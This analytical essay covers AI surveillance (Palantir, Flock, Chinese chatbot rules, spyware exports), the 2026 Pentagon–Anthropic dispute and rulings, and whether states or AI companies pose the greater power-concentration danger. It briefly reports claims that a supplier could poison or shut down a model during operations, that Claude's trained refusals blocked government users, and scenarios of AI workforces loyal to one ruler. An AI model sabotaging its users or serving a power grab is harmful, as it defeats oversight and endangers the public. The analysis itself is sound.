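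A Palantir app called ELITE shows ICE officers a map of people they might deport, with a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for the person's current address. *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* (Epstein, 2026) describes the app, drawing on reporting by 404 Media. Epstein, who works for the ACLU of Massachusetts, argues that automation lets the government monitor far more people than its staff could alone. Automation helps more with finding people than with deporting them, because officers still have to visit the address, and if the score is misleading they may go to another family's home.

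Officials use such tools for repression if they single out people for their opinions. Epstein says the State Department has done this when screening the social media of visa holders and applicants.

Palantir says it supplies software and its customers control the data. ICE decides whom to arrest, but Palantir's work makes it practical to search for many people at once. Palantir also has reasons to keep governments happy, since they provided more than half of its revenue in 2024. In 2025 the US Army signed an agreement under which it can spend up to $10 billion with the company over ten years.

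### Protection in return for help

After the attacks of September 2001, American phone companies helped the National Security Agency intercept communications without warrants, and customers sued the companies. In 2008 Congress passed a law that gave the companies retroactive immunity, which ended most of the lawsuits. The law also created Section 702, which allowed the government to make American companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. Resch reports that Section 702 lapsed in June 2026 because Congress failed to extend it. But collection may continue until about March 2027 because a court had already approved it.

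Since March 2022, China has required companies to register recommendation algorithms with its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, if the algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Within ten working days of starting the service, a company must report the algorithm's type and purpose and submit its own risk assessment. The regulator published its first list of descriptions in August 2022, covering 30 algorithms from firms such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The published descriptions are too brief for outsiders to tell how much officials learn about how each algorithm works.

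China has stricter rules for chatbots. Since August 2023, companies that offer them to the public have also had to pass a security assessment and make sure the content reflects "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard tells companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. A chatbot should refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions on banned subjects and no more than 5% of a sample of acceptable ones. Companies therefore do much of the government's censorship before the public can use a chatbot. The regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

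Other Chinese laws require companies to assist the police and the security services, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation to support intelligence work. Major firms must also have Communist Party committees, according to ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty*. In return, Chinese companies have a home market without Google, Facebook and X, which the government has blocked. Facial recognition companies also receive police contracts, and Beraja and colleagues found that these contracts helped them write more commercial software.

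Chinese companies sometimes resist government demands. In 2019 Alibaba and Tencent reportedly declined to give customers' loan data to a government-backed credit agency. But regulators can do great damage to a company that displeases them. In 2020 they stopped the stock market listing of Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, and the next year they fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion for abusing its market position.

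### Selling surveillance abroad

Companies also export systems developed for police at home. In 2019 the political scientist Steven Feldstein found that at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries, with Huawei alone supplying at least 50, and American companies supplied 32. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a 2023 paper by the same economists as *AI-tocracy*, counted 201 facial recognition deals by Chinese exporters and 128 by American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy the Chinese systems in years when they had unrest.

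Israel is the leading supplier of spyware, which secretly copies what is on a phone. Feldstein and Brian Kot counted 74 governments that bought commercial spyware or tools for extracting data from phones between 2011 and 2023, and 56 of them bought from companies based in Israel or connected with it. Israel's defence ministry has to approve such exports, so Israel can use them to win favours from other governments.

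Most of these figures predate the spread of language models, and they count countries and deals, not money or arrests. In *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance*, Dergacheva (2026) considers the main danger of AI in authoritarian states to be the ability to suppress any protest. The evidence from China and Iran doesn't show that AI gives them that ability. Importing Chinese cameras also doesn't give a government the large police force that acts on their results in China.

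### Who gains control?

Scholars disagree about which side gains from these arrangements. Srivastava and Bullock describe an "entanglement" of public and private power, in which technology companies become part of how states govern without replacing them. In their terms, a state has sovereignty over AI when it can make rules for companies, as the European Union does in its AI Act. It has sovereignty through AI when it uses AI, most of it private, to do its own work, such as policing or collecting taxes. A government that wants both has to discipline the companies it relies on, so Srivastava and Bullock expect cooperation and conflict at the same time.

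Barrett-Taylor and Ford think states are giving up control. A defence ministry used to specify a weapon, pay for it and own it. Under what they call "war as a service", the ministry subscribes to software that may run on one company's cloud and use another's model. They add that a company whose computers support everything from tax collection to fighting is harder for a state to dismiss than a mercenary.

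"Regulatory capture" usually means that companies get a regulator to serve their interests, but ECAEF, a free-market foundation in Liechtenstein, argues that governments are now capturing companies whose technology has become critical. Its main evidence is the American government's attempt to punish Anthropic for refusing certain military uses of its models. ECAEF expects AI companies to remain private in name while governments take strategic control, and thinks Western countries under stress end up with much the same result as China.

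Both arguments depend on whether the government or the company can more easily replace the other. If an army can choose between several models and the company needs its business, the army can set the terms. If only one company can run the system, the army has to listen to it. ECAEF's comparison with China goes too far as long as American companies can still take their government to court. Barrett-Taylor and Ford say little about a government's power to threaten its suppliers. For the people under surveillance, capture might not change much, because their data reaches the authorities whichever side is in charge.

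### A city hires a camera company

Flock's camera network in Washington state shows how hard it can be to tell who is in control. State law bars police from using local resources for civil immigration enforcement, but the University of Washington Center for Human Rights (UWCHR) found that the Border Patrol made thousands of searches of local camera networks between May and August 2025. At least eight police forces had shared their data directly with the Border Patrol, which also searched the networks of at least ten others that had not explicitly authorised it.

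UWCHR could not establish how the Border Patrol gained access to those ten networks. Flock may have granted it, or the local police may have ticked a box called "National Lookup" without realising what it did. In June 2025 Flock's chief executive had said that sharing was "a local decision. Not my decision, and not Flock's decision." In August the company admitted that it had run a pilot programme with Customs and Border Protection and had "inadvertently provided inaccurate information". It then put federal users in a separate category, outside the statewide and nationwide searches.

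| Decision | Who makes it | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Installing the cameras | The city or its police | The city, but not a driver who needs the road |
| Sharing the data | Local police, using options that Flock designs | Local police, if they know who has access, or Flock |
| Searching for a car | A federal agent | The agent's superiors, or a judge if courts require a warrant |
| Stopping the driver | Officers on the spot | The same officers |

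The network helps federal agents find people, whom only public officers may detain. The company decided what the sharing options were and which of them the police could see, a role that is easy to overlook when the network is treated as state power.

Flock has power over public bodies because it controls information that thousands of them want, and cities depend on it to tell them who has searched their cameras. But its control over searches is limited, since UWCHR also found local officers running them for immigration agencies, which no setting for federal users would prevent. In May 2025 a Texas sheriff's office searched 83,000 cameras, some of them in Washington, for a woman who was said to have ended her own pregnancy. The sheriff told 404 Media that her family feared for her safety.

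Cities can cancel their contracts for Flock's surveillance cameras. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* reports that the campaign group Secure Justice counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, including 90 in August 2026. Curl's (2026) *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* reported in July that the Los Angeles police had ended their contract.

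One city's departure protects drivers less than it might seem, because they also pass other cities' cameras. Suppose a driver passes cameras belonging to n police forces, and each has stopped sharing with probability d, independently of the others. Then

chance that at least one still shares = 1 − dⁿ

With five forces, a federal search has a 97% chance of finding the car if half of all forces have stopped sharing data, and a 67% chance if four-fifths have. Most of a region's forces would have to stop sharing before a search became likely to miss the car.

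A person wrongly flagged by the system can try to sue both the company and the government. Chrisanna Elser of Colorado sued Flock, two towns, a police sergeant and his chief in October 2026, according to ABC News' *Woman sues Flock, officer after cameras used in alleged mistaken theft charge* (2026). The sergeant had accused her of stealing a $25 package after Flock's cameras recorded her truck in the area. She produced footage from the truck and location data from her phone, and her summons was voided within three weeks.

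Each defendant may be able to avoid liability. A city is liable under federal civil rights law only if its own policy or custom caused the harm. Individual officers have immunity unless they broke clearly established law. Flock can say its camera was accurate, since Elser agreed she had driven through the town, and that the sergeant drew the wrong conclusion. That defence would be harder to use if the data were wrong. LEX 18's *Woman hires attorney after Flock camera database error leads to gunpoint stop* (2026) reports that a Milwaukee woman, Amber Newell, hired a lawyer in August 2026 after a database error led police to stop her at gunpoint. She lost two jobs as a result.

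Federal agents are even harder to sue. In 2022 the Supreme Court refused to let a man claim damages from a Border Patrol agent for violating his constitutional rights. Someone in Newell's position could sue the United States for certain wrongs, such as false arrest, but would first have to find out that federal agents had searched for her car. Flock gives each police force a monthly list of searches by outside agencies. When UWCHR asked for these lists, five Washington cities refused, arguing that the lists were not public records because the police had never looked at them.

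## Must a state control private AI to keep its monopoly on violence?

In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fell out with Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, over who should decide how the armed forces use the company's AI. Several commentators concluded that a state gives up its monopoly on violence if it lets a private company make such decisions, but the courts ruled on much narrower questions.

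### The dispute

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The fullest account of the later dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for purposes such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the defence department told the company to drop all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

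Anthropic objected to Claude killing without human supervision because, it said, Claude was not reliable enough, a problem that better models might fix. It objected to mass surveillance mainly on principle. Some of the surveillance it feared is legal, such as buying records of people's movements without a warrant, and AI could combine such records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would still have allowed this.

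On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that otherwise he would label the company a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. On the day the company received the designation letter, Emil Michael, the official negotiating with it, emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying he thought they were "very close".

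The department also complained about how Anthropic might behave during operations. Michael said the company had suggested in December that officials could phone it in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two restrictions. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, apparently the seizure of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic denied having objected, and Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department so before the designation.

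### What the courts decided

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the two laws provide for different kinds of review. The courts reached opposite results, but they were reviewing different actions.

| | Judge Lin, San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court, Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Trump's order to agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors, and the designation under a defence procurement law | Claude's exclusion from the department's supply chain under a 2018 law |
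| Whose sabotage or interference counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond first | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
| Result | Mostly for Anthropic | For the government, 2–1 |

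Lin ruled that the procurement law is about covert sabotage, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on its terms. She found no good reason to expect sabotage. After Anthropic delivers a model to the military, it cannot alter the model, switch it off or see what people ask it. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation, but the government later dropped this claim and argued instead that the company might poison a future version. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

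Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she stressed that the department can choose its suppliers and lawfully end its contracts. But the government's lawyers admitted that Hegseth's ban on contractors had no basis in any statute.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The disagreement about the overseas operation had also left officials unsure whether Claude would work when they needed it. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas was concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down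 unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

The judges also saw the facts differently. In Lin's account, the two disputed restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. The refusals she describes happened at a public health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The appeals court gave more weight to Anthropic's ability to build restrictions into its models.

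Other AI companies have that ability too, since they also train their models to refuse some requests. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined Katsas's opinion, called the technology "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government reports in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If unpredictability is enough to exclude a supplier, the department could exclude almost any AI company it disagreed with. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that the majority should not have relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, because Congress's own record shows that it had other threats in mind.

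The two rulings together keep Claude out of the department's systems and out of other firms' work for the department, but let Anthropic sell to other agencies and do unrelated business with military contractors. Neither court ruled that the government must control private AI, or that it may force Anthropic to supply Claude. Hegseth apparently never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no judge has had to decide whether he could.

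Both rulings could still change. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's decision. In the other case, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The judges had not decided by mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks they will probably agree to a rehearing, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

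### The monopoly argument

The case for state control has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A state needs a monopoly on force.
2. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, is or soon will be comparable to a weapon of mass destruction.
3. A company that decides how such AI may be used holds a force that rivals the state's.
4. The state must therefore control frontier AI.

The economics writer Noah Smith comes closest to making this argument in full, in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. He argues that a government could no longer make laws or keep people safe if a private militia could defeat its army, which is why Americans may own guns but not working tanks or nuclear bombs. Smith thinks a company in sole control of a superintelligent AI would make its chief executive "the Emperor of Earth". He calls Amodei a friend and dislikes Hegseth's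 methods, but he concludes that AI companies must either submit to the state's monopoly or try to overthrow the state.

Technology analyst Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* that a government with an army will not tolerate an "independent power structure" that seeks to escape its control, whatever the contract says. He compares Anthropic's dispute with the government to international law, which he considers "fake" because nobody can enforce it against a powerful country. He thinks that unless Anthropic accepts a subordinate position, the government will destroy it or remove Amodei.

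Palmer Luckey, whom Thompson quotes, asks whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. He also argues that apparently simple restrictions are hard to apply. Somebody has to decide whether a weapon is "autonomous", or whether a warship off another country's coast is there for defence, and a contract that limits such uses gives the company a say in that decision. Luckey founded Anduril, which sells weapons to the Pentagon, so he has an interest in being seen as an accommodating supplier.

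These claims need different evidence. Luckey's argument would apply equally to a radar or a rifle, so it does not depend on AI being especially dangerous. Smith's argument fails if a state can function while private companies control powerful AI. Thompson's claim is a prediction, so it could be correct even if the government would be wrong to act that way.

Events since Thompson wrote have not gone entirely as he expected. The government did try to cut Anthropic off from its business partners, but Judge Lin blocked the attempt in March. In April officials were discussing how to work with the company on its new model, Mythos, and by August they had complied with Lin's order for more than five months. Thompson could fairly reply that he was talking about much more powerful AI, and that governments will be less patient when more is at stake.

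### Is refusing to supply a use of force?

Anthropic threatened nobody and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, though critics accused it of trying to seize a veto over the armed forces. If a chemical manufacturer refuses to make poison gas for an army, it does not gain an army of its own, and the army has to buy the gas elsewhere or do without.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's ability to withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology can endanger operations even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. The Starlink outage during Ukraine's advance near Kherson in 2022 is a good example.

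The danger therefore depends a great deal on when a company refuses. If it refuses before signing a contract, commanders can plan without its product. If it cuts off a service during a battle, people may die before anyone can find a replacement. Anthropic's refusal was of the less dangerous kind, because it came during contract talks and the company could not switch off the models it had already delivered. (The suggestion that officials might phone for permission, if Michael described it accurately, would have been a worse arrangement.)

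The number of other suppliers also matters. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many others to choose from, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Trump banned Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal would have hurt the military much more if Claude had been years ahead of every other model, because an army without it might lose to a foreign army that had a similar model. Anthropic would then have considerable power over the government, but still no armed force of its own.

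Smith's emperor scenario is a different danger, in which a company uses its own AI to overpower everyone else. A contract with the Pentagon would do little to prevent that. If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses", it would still have owned Claude, trained every new version and run as many copies as it could afford. The exclusion also leaves Claude under the company's control. If the government believed that Anthropic was building a rival to the US military, it would have had to inspect the company's computers or limit what it could build, rather than argue over terms of service.

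### What sort of monopoly does a state need?

Weber defines the state by its monopoly on the right to use force. Under that definition, private companies can make arms or own other powerful technology without breaking the monopoly.

Smith's premise goes further, because it requires the state to be able to defeat any private rival. Weber's definition gives him some support, since the state must claim its monopoly successfully, and a government that would lose a fight with a company could hardly do so for long. Thomas Hobbes similarly argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a sovereign who gives up control of the armed forces gains nothing by keeping the power to judge disputes, because he can't enforce his decisions.

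The founders of the United States did not fully accept the idea of a state monopoly on violence. In *The Federalist* No. 46 (1788), James Madison told readers who feared the new federal government that its army could have at most about 30,000 men, while the state militias could raise nearly half a million. He thought it an advantage that the central government could not overpower everyone else. But those militias answered to elected state governments, whereas an AI company answers to its directors and shareholders. Madison's example shows that a republic can divide armed force among public bodies, but it does not show that a republic can safely leave such force to a business.

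A weaker version of the first premise seems easier to defend. Under it, the state must be able to stop private groups from using force without its permission, but it need not own every technology that might help them or decide how companies use it. Even nuclear weapons fit this version. Private contractors run the American laboratories and factories that design and assemble them, but they do so on government property and under government orders, and only the president can authorise the weapons' use.

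### Is AI like a nuclear weapon?

This comparison comes partly from Amodei. In January 2026, he said that a plan to let China buy advanced AI chips was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson took the analogy literally and argued that if a private company had invented nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have every reason to destroy the company. That is a fair reply to such strong language, but Amodei may have been exaggerating to make a point about exports, and his choice of words is not evidence of what AI can do.

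A nuclear bomb destroys a city by itself, while an AI model has to act through something else, such as a hacked power station, a laboratory, a fleet of drones or a person who follows its advice. Smith imagines a bitter teenager who has an AI agent design a deadly virus, but the agent still has to find a laboratory to make it. Police and regulators can therefore watch the laboratories as well as the model.

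AI also has many more peaceful uses than hydrogen bombs do. Smith recognises the problem and compares AI agents with cars, which can kill crowds but which people may own because banning them would wreck the economy. Taking all frontier AI out of private hands would disrupt hospitals, banks and software firms. A military advantage in AI also may not last. A country with a few nuclear warheads can deter its enemies for decades, but a company with the best model may lose its lead when a competitor trains a better one.

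Thompson acknowledged that the models at the time were "obviously" not yet powerful enough to rival the US military. He and Smith wrote within about a week of Trump's order, and AI has improved a lot since. According to Lin's order, news reports in April said that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, which Anthropic was then offering for defensive cybersecurity work. Insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI have since described unreleased models that are difficult to contain. The nuclear comparison is therefore less far-fetched than it was in March, at least for hacking. It is still premature for holding territory or guarding prisoners, because a company would need machines or people to do that.

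If the comparison is right, it supports much more than the Pentagon asked for. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the American government ownership of all the country's fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used to make bombs. It did not let private owners keep the material on condition that they sold it to the army for all lawful purposes. By the same reasoning, the state should take control of OpenAI's and Google's models too, however cooperative those companies are.

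Thompson's support for open-source AI, which anyone can download and run, is hard to reconcile with the comparison to nuclear weapons. He thinks the best defence against AI is more AI, but few people would say the same of nuclear weapons. He might say that open models stop any one company from becoming too strong, but if they were as dangerous as that, they would end the state's monopoly on violence. Smith is more consistent, because he worries that the public already has AI agents with no licensing or central monitoring, and suggests regulating them as weapons.

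### Can a government just cancel the contract?

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer and former adviser to the Trump White House, agrees with Luckey up to a point. In a post that Smith quotes, he says it does not sound right for private companies to limit how the military uses technology, and that the military probably shouldn't accept such terms. But both the Biden and Trump administrations accepted them, until Trump's changed its mind. Ball argues that the department's rational response was to cancel the contract and explain why. In his view, by threatening to ruin the company, the department told all businesses in the country that their property was safe only while they obeyed the government. Ball later joined a brief supporting Anthropic in court.

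Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, likewise points out that the department used a rarely invoked law instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement. The government argued that cancelling its own contract would not stop other suppliers from putting Claude into products they sold to the military. Lin was not persuaded, writing that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontractors and that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memorandum justifying the designation.

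The reply is still partly reasonable. An army that doesn't trust a component has good reason to keep it out of equipment that other firms build for it, but not to stop those firms from using it in unrelated work. Under Hegseth's announcement, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have had to choose between their military contracts and Anthropic, which relies on their computers. Ball's objection is therefore very strong against the ban on contractors, but weaker against the exclusion that the appeals court upheld.

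Hegseth's two threats also seem to contradict each other, as both Anthropic and Lin pointed out. The supply chain label implied that Claude was too dangerous to use, while invoking the Defense Production Act would have implied that it was too important to do without. A government could consistently need a product and distrust its supplier. But if officials had feared that Anthropic would sabotage its models, forcing the company to keep supplying them would have been a strange solution.

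Luckey's point about elected leaders leaves open what those leaders may do. Voters also elect Congress, which had passed no law allowing Hegseth to impose his ban on contractors. The executive branch interprets many surveillance laws for itself, often in secret, so "all lawful uses" can mean whatever its lawyers consider lawful. Thompson concedes that the National Security Agency has been "aggressive and creative" in interpreting such laws. He proposes new laws and stronger oversight instead of relying on a company executive's conscience. In principle that is better, because Amodei could change his mind or lose his job, but it gives no protection until Congress acts.

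A reader of Smith's article worried that if a government can use the label against any company it dislikes, a Democratic president could one day use it against SpaceX, Palantir or Anduril. Luckey might then be less comfortable with his argument.

### Would state control remove a check on repression?

The two uses that Anthropic refused would both help a government that wanted to repress its citizens. Mass surveillance could identify opponents, and autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might disobey. A supplier can make repression harder by refusing such uses, but not if the state controls it completely.

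It is a limited protection, however. Anthropic's terms mentioned only the surveillance of Americans, so they did nothing for foreigners, and they allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence. A government can also go to another company. Suppose each of n suppliers independently refuses a repressive request with probability r. Then

chance that every supplier refuses = rⁿ

If each supplier has a 50% chance of refusing a government, independently of the others, a government that depends on one supplier has a 50% chance of being turned down. With five suppliers, the chance that they all refuse is only about 3%. A company's refusal is most useful against repression when the state has no alternative, which is also when Smith and Thompson have most reason to worry about the company's power. Competition would reduce that power, but it would also make it easier for the state to find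 a willing supplier.

One company's public refusal may encourage other suppliers to refuse. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. This might make those companies more cautious, but OpenAI had already announced its own agreement by then. That agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". His opinion is poor evidence of how well the safety layer works, because OpenAI was a competitor that had just won the business.

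### Forms of control

"Control" can mean several things, and the argument from the state's monopoly supports some of them better than others.

| Form of control | What the government gains | What the company can still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement terms | A product it can use as it wishes, if a supplier agrees | To sell on those terms |
| Regulation or licensing | Power to inspect, set conditions and forbid dangerous work | To work for the military |
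| Compelled supply | Use of the product even if the company objects | Uses that the order does not cover |
| Nationalisation | The models, the computers and all decisions about them | Nothing, though individual staff can resign |

Procurement terms are enough for Luckey's purposes if some capable company accepts them. The department can insist on "all lawful uses" and decline to buy from any company that refuses. This keeps executives out of military decisions, but it gives the government no information about what a company is doing with its most powerful models.

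Regulation is a better answer to Smith's emperor. Inspectors could check how a company uses its largest data centres, and the government could require a licence to train or run models above a certain capability. Private American companies have owned nuclear reactors under similar conditions since the 1950s. A licensed AI company could still decline to help with surveillance. But inspectors may not be able to recognise a dangerous ability or a secret loyalty in a model as reliably as they can measure uranium.

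It is legally uncertain how far the US government can force an AI company to supply it. The Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones, so he could probably make a company sell the government a service it already offers. It is less clear that he could make the company drop its terms of use, and less clear still that he could order its engineers to retrain a model. A similar question arose in 2016, when the FBI obtained an order under a different law for Apple to write software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI found another way into the phone before the courts could settle the matter. Compulsion may also work badly in practice, because the government would be relying on unwilling engineers at a company whose goodwill it doubts.

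American presidents have taken over private industries. Woodrow Wilson seized the railways in December 1917 under a wartime law, and the government ran them until 1920. Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled against him because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power. In a concurring opinion that lawyers still rely on, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. Nationalising an AI company would therefore almost certainly require a new law and compensation for its owners.

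In remarks that Smith quotes, Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, warned that the public will demand nationalisation if Silicon Valley takes everyone's office jobs and also refuses to help the military. Palantir sells software to the military, so Karp, like Luckey, benefits when other companies cooperate with the military. He may be right about public anger, but anger about jobs is a different reason for nationalisation from the one Smith gives, and the government could address it through taxes or welfare without taking over the companies.

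Nationalisation would end the risk that a chief executive uses the company's AI against the state. It would also give whoever controls the government the most capable models, the computers to run them and the staff who know how they work. In Forethought's scenarios, a head of state needs this access to build a workforce loyal only to him. Some researchers might resign in protest, as soldiers sometimes desert, but the government would still have the models.

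## Is state power or corporate power over AI the greater danger?

Whether the public would gain from nationalising AI companies depends on whether it has more reason to fear the companies or the government. The answer varies, because democracies restrain their rulers more than autocracies do, and a firm with strong competitors has less power than a firm with none.

### Six criteria

| | Autocracy | Democracy | One dominant firm | Several competing firms |
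|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst harm possible | Mass killing and lasting tyranny | The same, if a leader first escapes elections and courts | Cutting people off from work, money or services, or a state's harms if it acquires force | Similar harms, but usually from one firm at a time |
| Likelihood | Repression is already happening | Low for tyranny, higher for particular abuses | Unknown, since no AI firm has had such a lead | Low for a seizure of power, high for small abuses |
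| Ability to leave | Emigration, which the state may forbid | Emigration, which is legal but costly | Poor, even for people who emigrate | Fairly good if switching is cheap |
| Accountability | To a small circle of supporters | To voters, courts and legislators | To shareholders, and to states that can enforce their laws | To customers as well |
| Ease of reversal | Hard without a split at the top or an uprising | Elections, provided the losers leave | Legal action, while the state is still stronger | Switching, or legal action |
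| People who must cooperate | Many, but fewer with automation | Many, in institutions that can block one another | Its staff, and somebody else's police | Staff at several firms |

Governments have done most of the worst deliberate harm. In *The totalitarian threat*, a 2008 chapter, the American economist Bryan Caplan writes that brutal governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. Companies' products can kill on a similar scale. The World Health Organization has estimated that tobacco killed about 100 million people in that century. But tobacco firms sold cigarettes to make money, not to kill smokers, and some of the sellers were state monopolies. An AI company could likewise do great damage by selling a harmful product to a billion customers. It could not round up its critics without armed force, which few companies since the East India Company have had.

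State repression is also more common than corporate tyranny. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Some of their governments, such as China's, already use AI against opponents. Democracies occasionally turn into dictatorships, but mature ones almost never have coups. AI companies have no comparable record, because they have had powerful models for only a few years. Companies are more likely than states, though, to harm people by raising prices or closing accounts.

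People usually have to emigrate to escape a government. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes world government partly because people harmed by one could not "vote with their feet". The same objection applies to a single company that supplies everyone's AI, which might be harder to escape than an ordinary government because moving abroad would make no difference.

Voters can remove a democratic government, while the head of a company answers mainly to its board and shareholders. But a company also has to obey courts and legislatures, which an autocrat controls or ignores. This makes a dominant firm more accountable than an autocracy as long as some state can enforce a judgment against it. If no state can, a court order to break up the firm would have no effect.

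States and companies have both needed large staffs to exercise power. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. AI could let a few people do work on that scale without persuading anyone else that it was a good idea. Company leaders may be able to do this before rulers can, because engineers are easier to automate than soldiers, although rulers already have soldiers.

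By these criteria, an autocracy is the most dangerous of the four and a group of competing firms the least. A democracy and a dominant firm are harder to rank. Only the democracy has prisons and an army, but its institutions can block one another, whereas hardly anyone inside the firm can overrule its leader.

### The case against the state

Mises Wire's *The Threats of AI Come from the State* makes a blunt libertarian case that the state is the greater danger. It argues that AI experts warn about "bad actors" but overlook the state, which has the worst record. Big companies may win favours from a government, but "it is clear who holds the reins". The article adds that American agencies funded the early research behind today's AI.

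The point about funding is weak, because paying for research decades ago did not enable the Pentagon to make Anthropic drop two restrictions in 2026. Who will have control once AI is much stronger is the very question in dispute. The argument's better point is that a state that wants to repress people with AI already has police, courts and prisons to use it with, while a company would have to acquire them.

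Caplan is more interested in how long tyranny could last. In a summary of his chapter, published on Econlib (2005), he notes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's ended after less than 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China became less repressive after Mao died. Caplan asks whether this was inevitable or just luck.

Caplan's answer depends on succession. A totalitarian regime survives if each generation of leaders believes in it as firmly as the last. But while freer countries exist, the regime has to let some future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what those leaders see abroad weakens their faith. He therefore fears two developments above all: technology that solves the problem of succession, and a world government, which would leave no freer countries to compare it with. In a later post on Econlib (2008),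 he gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. He called this guesswork and said he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

AI makes his argument more pressing than it was in 2008. 80,000 Hours suggests that a government run by AI systems could preserve a dictator's values after his death. A regime with good automated researchers might also keep up with its rivals without sending anyone to study abroad. However, neither advantage is limited to states. Companies have long been able to survive a change of leader, because a board can replace a chief executive without changing the firm's purpose. A company that somehow came to rule a country might therefore be quite durable.

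Dario Amodei also ranks states as more dangerous than companies. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* lists, in order of severity, who might use AI to seize or entrench power: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres and, last, AI companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that he admitted it was "somewhat awkward" to warn about AI companies as the head of one. He thinks they have the computers, the expertise and influence over a great many users, but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. In his view, much of what they would need to do to build an autocracy would be illegal, or at least look very suspicious.

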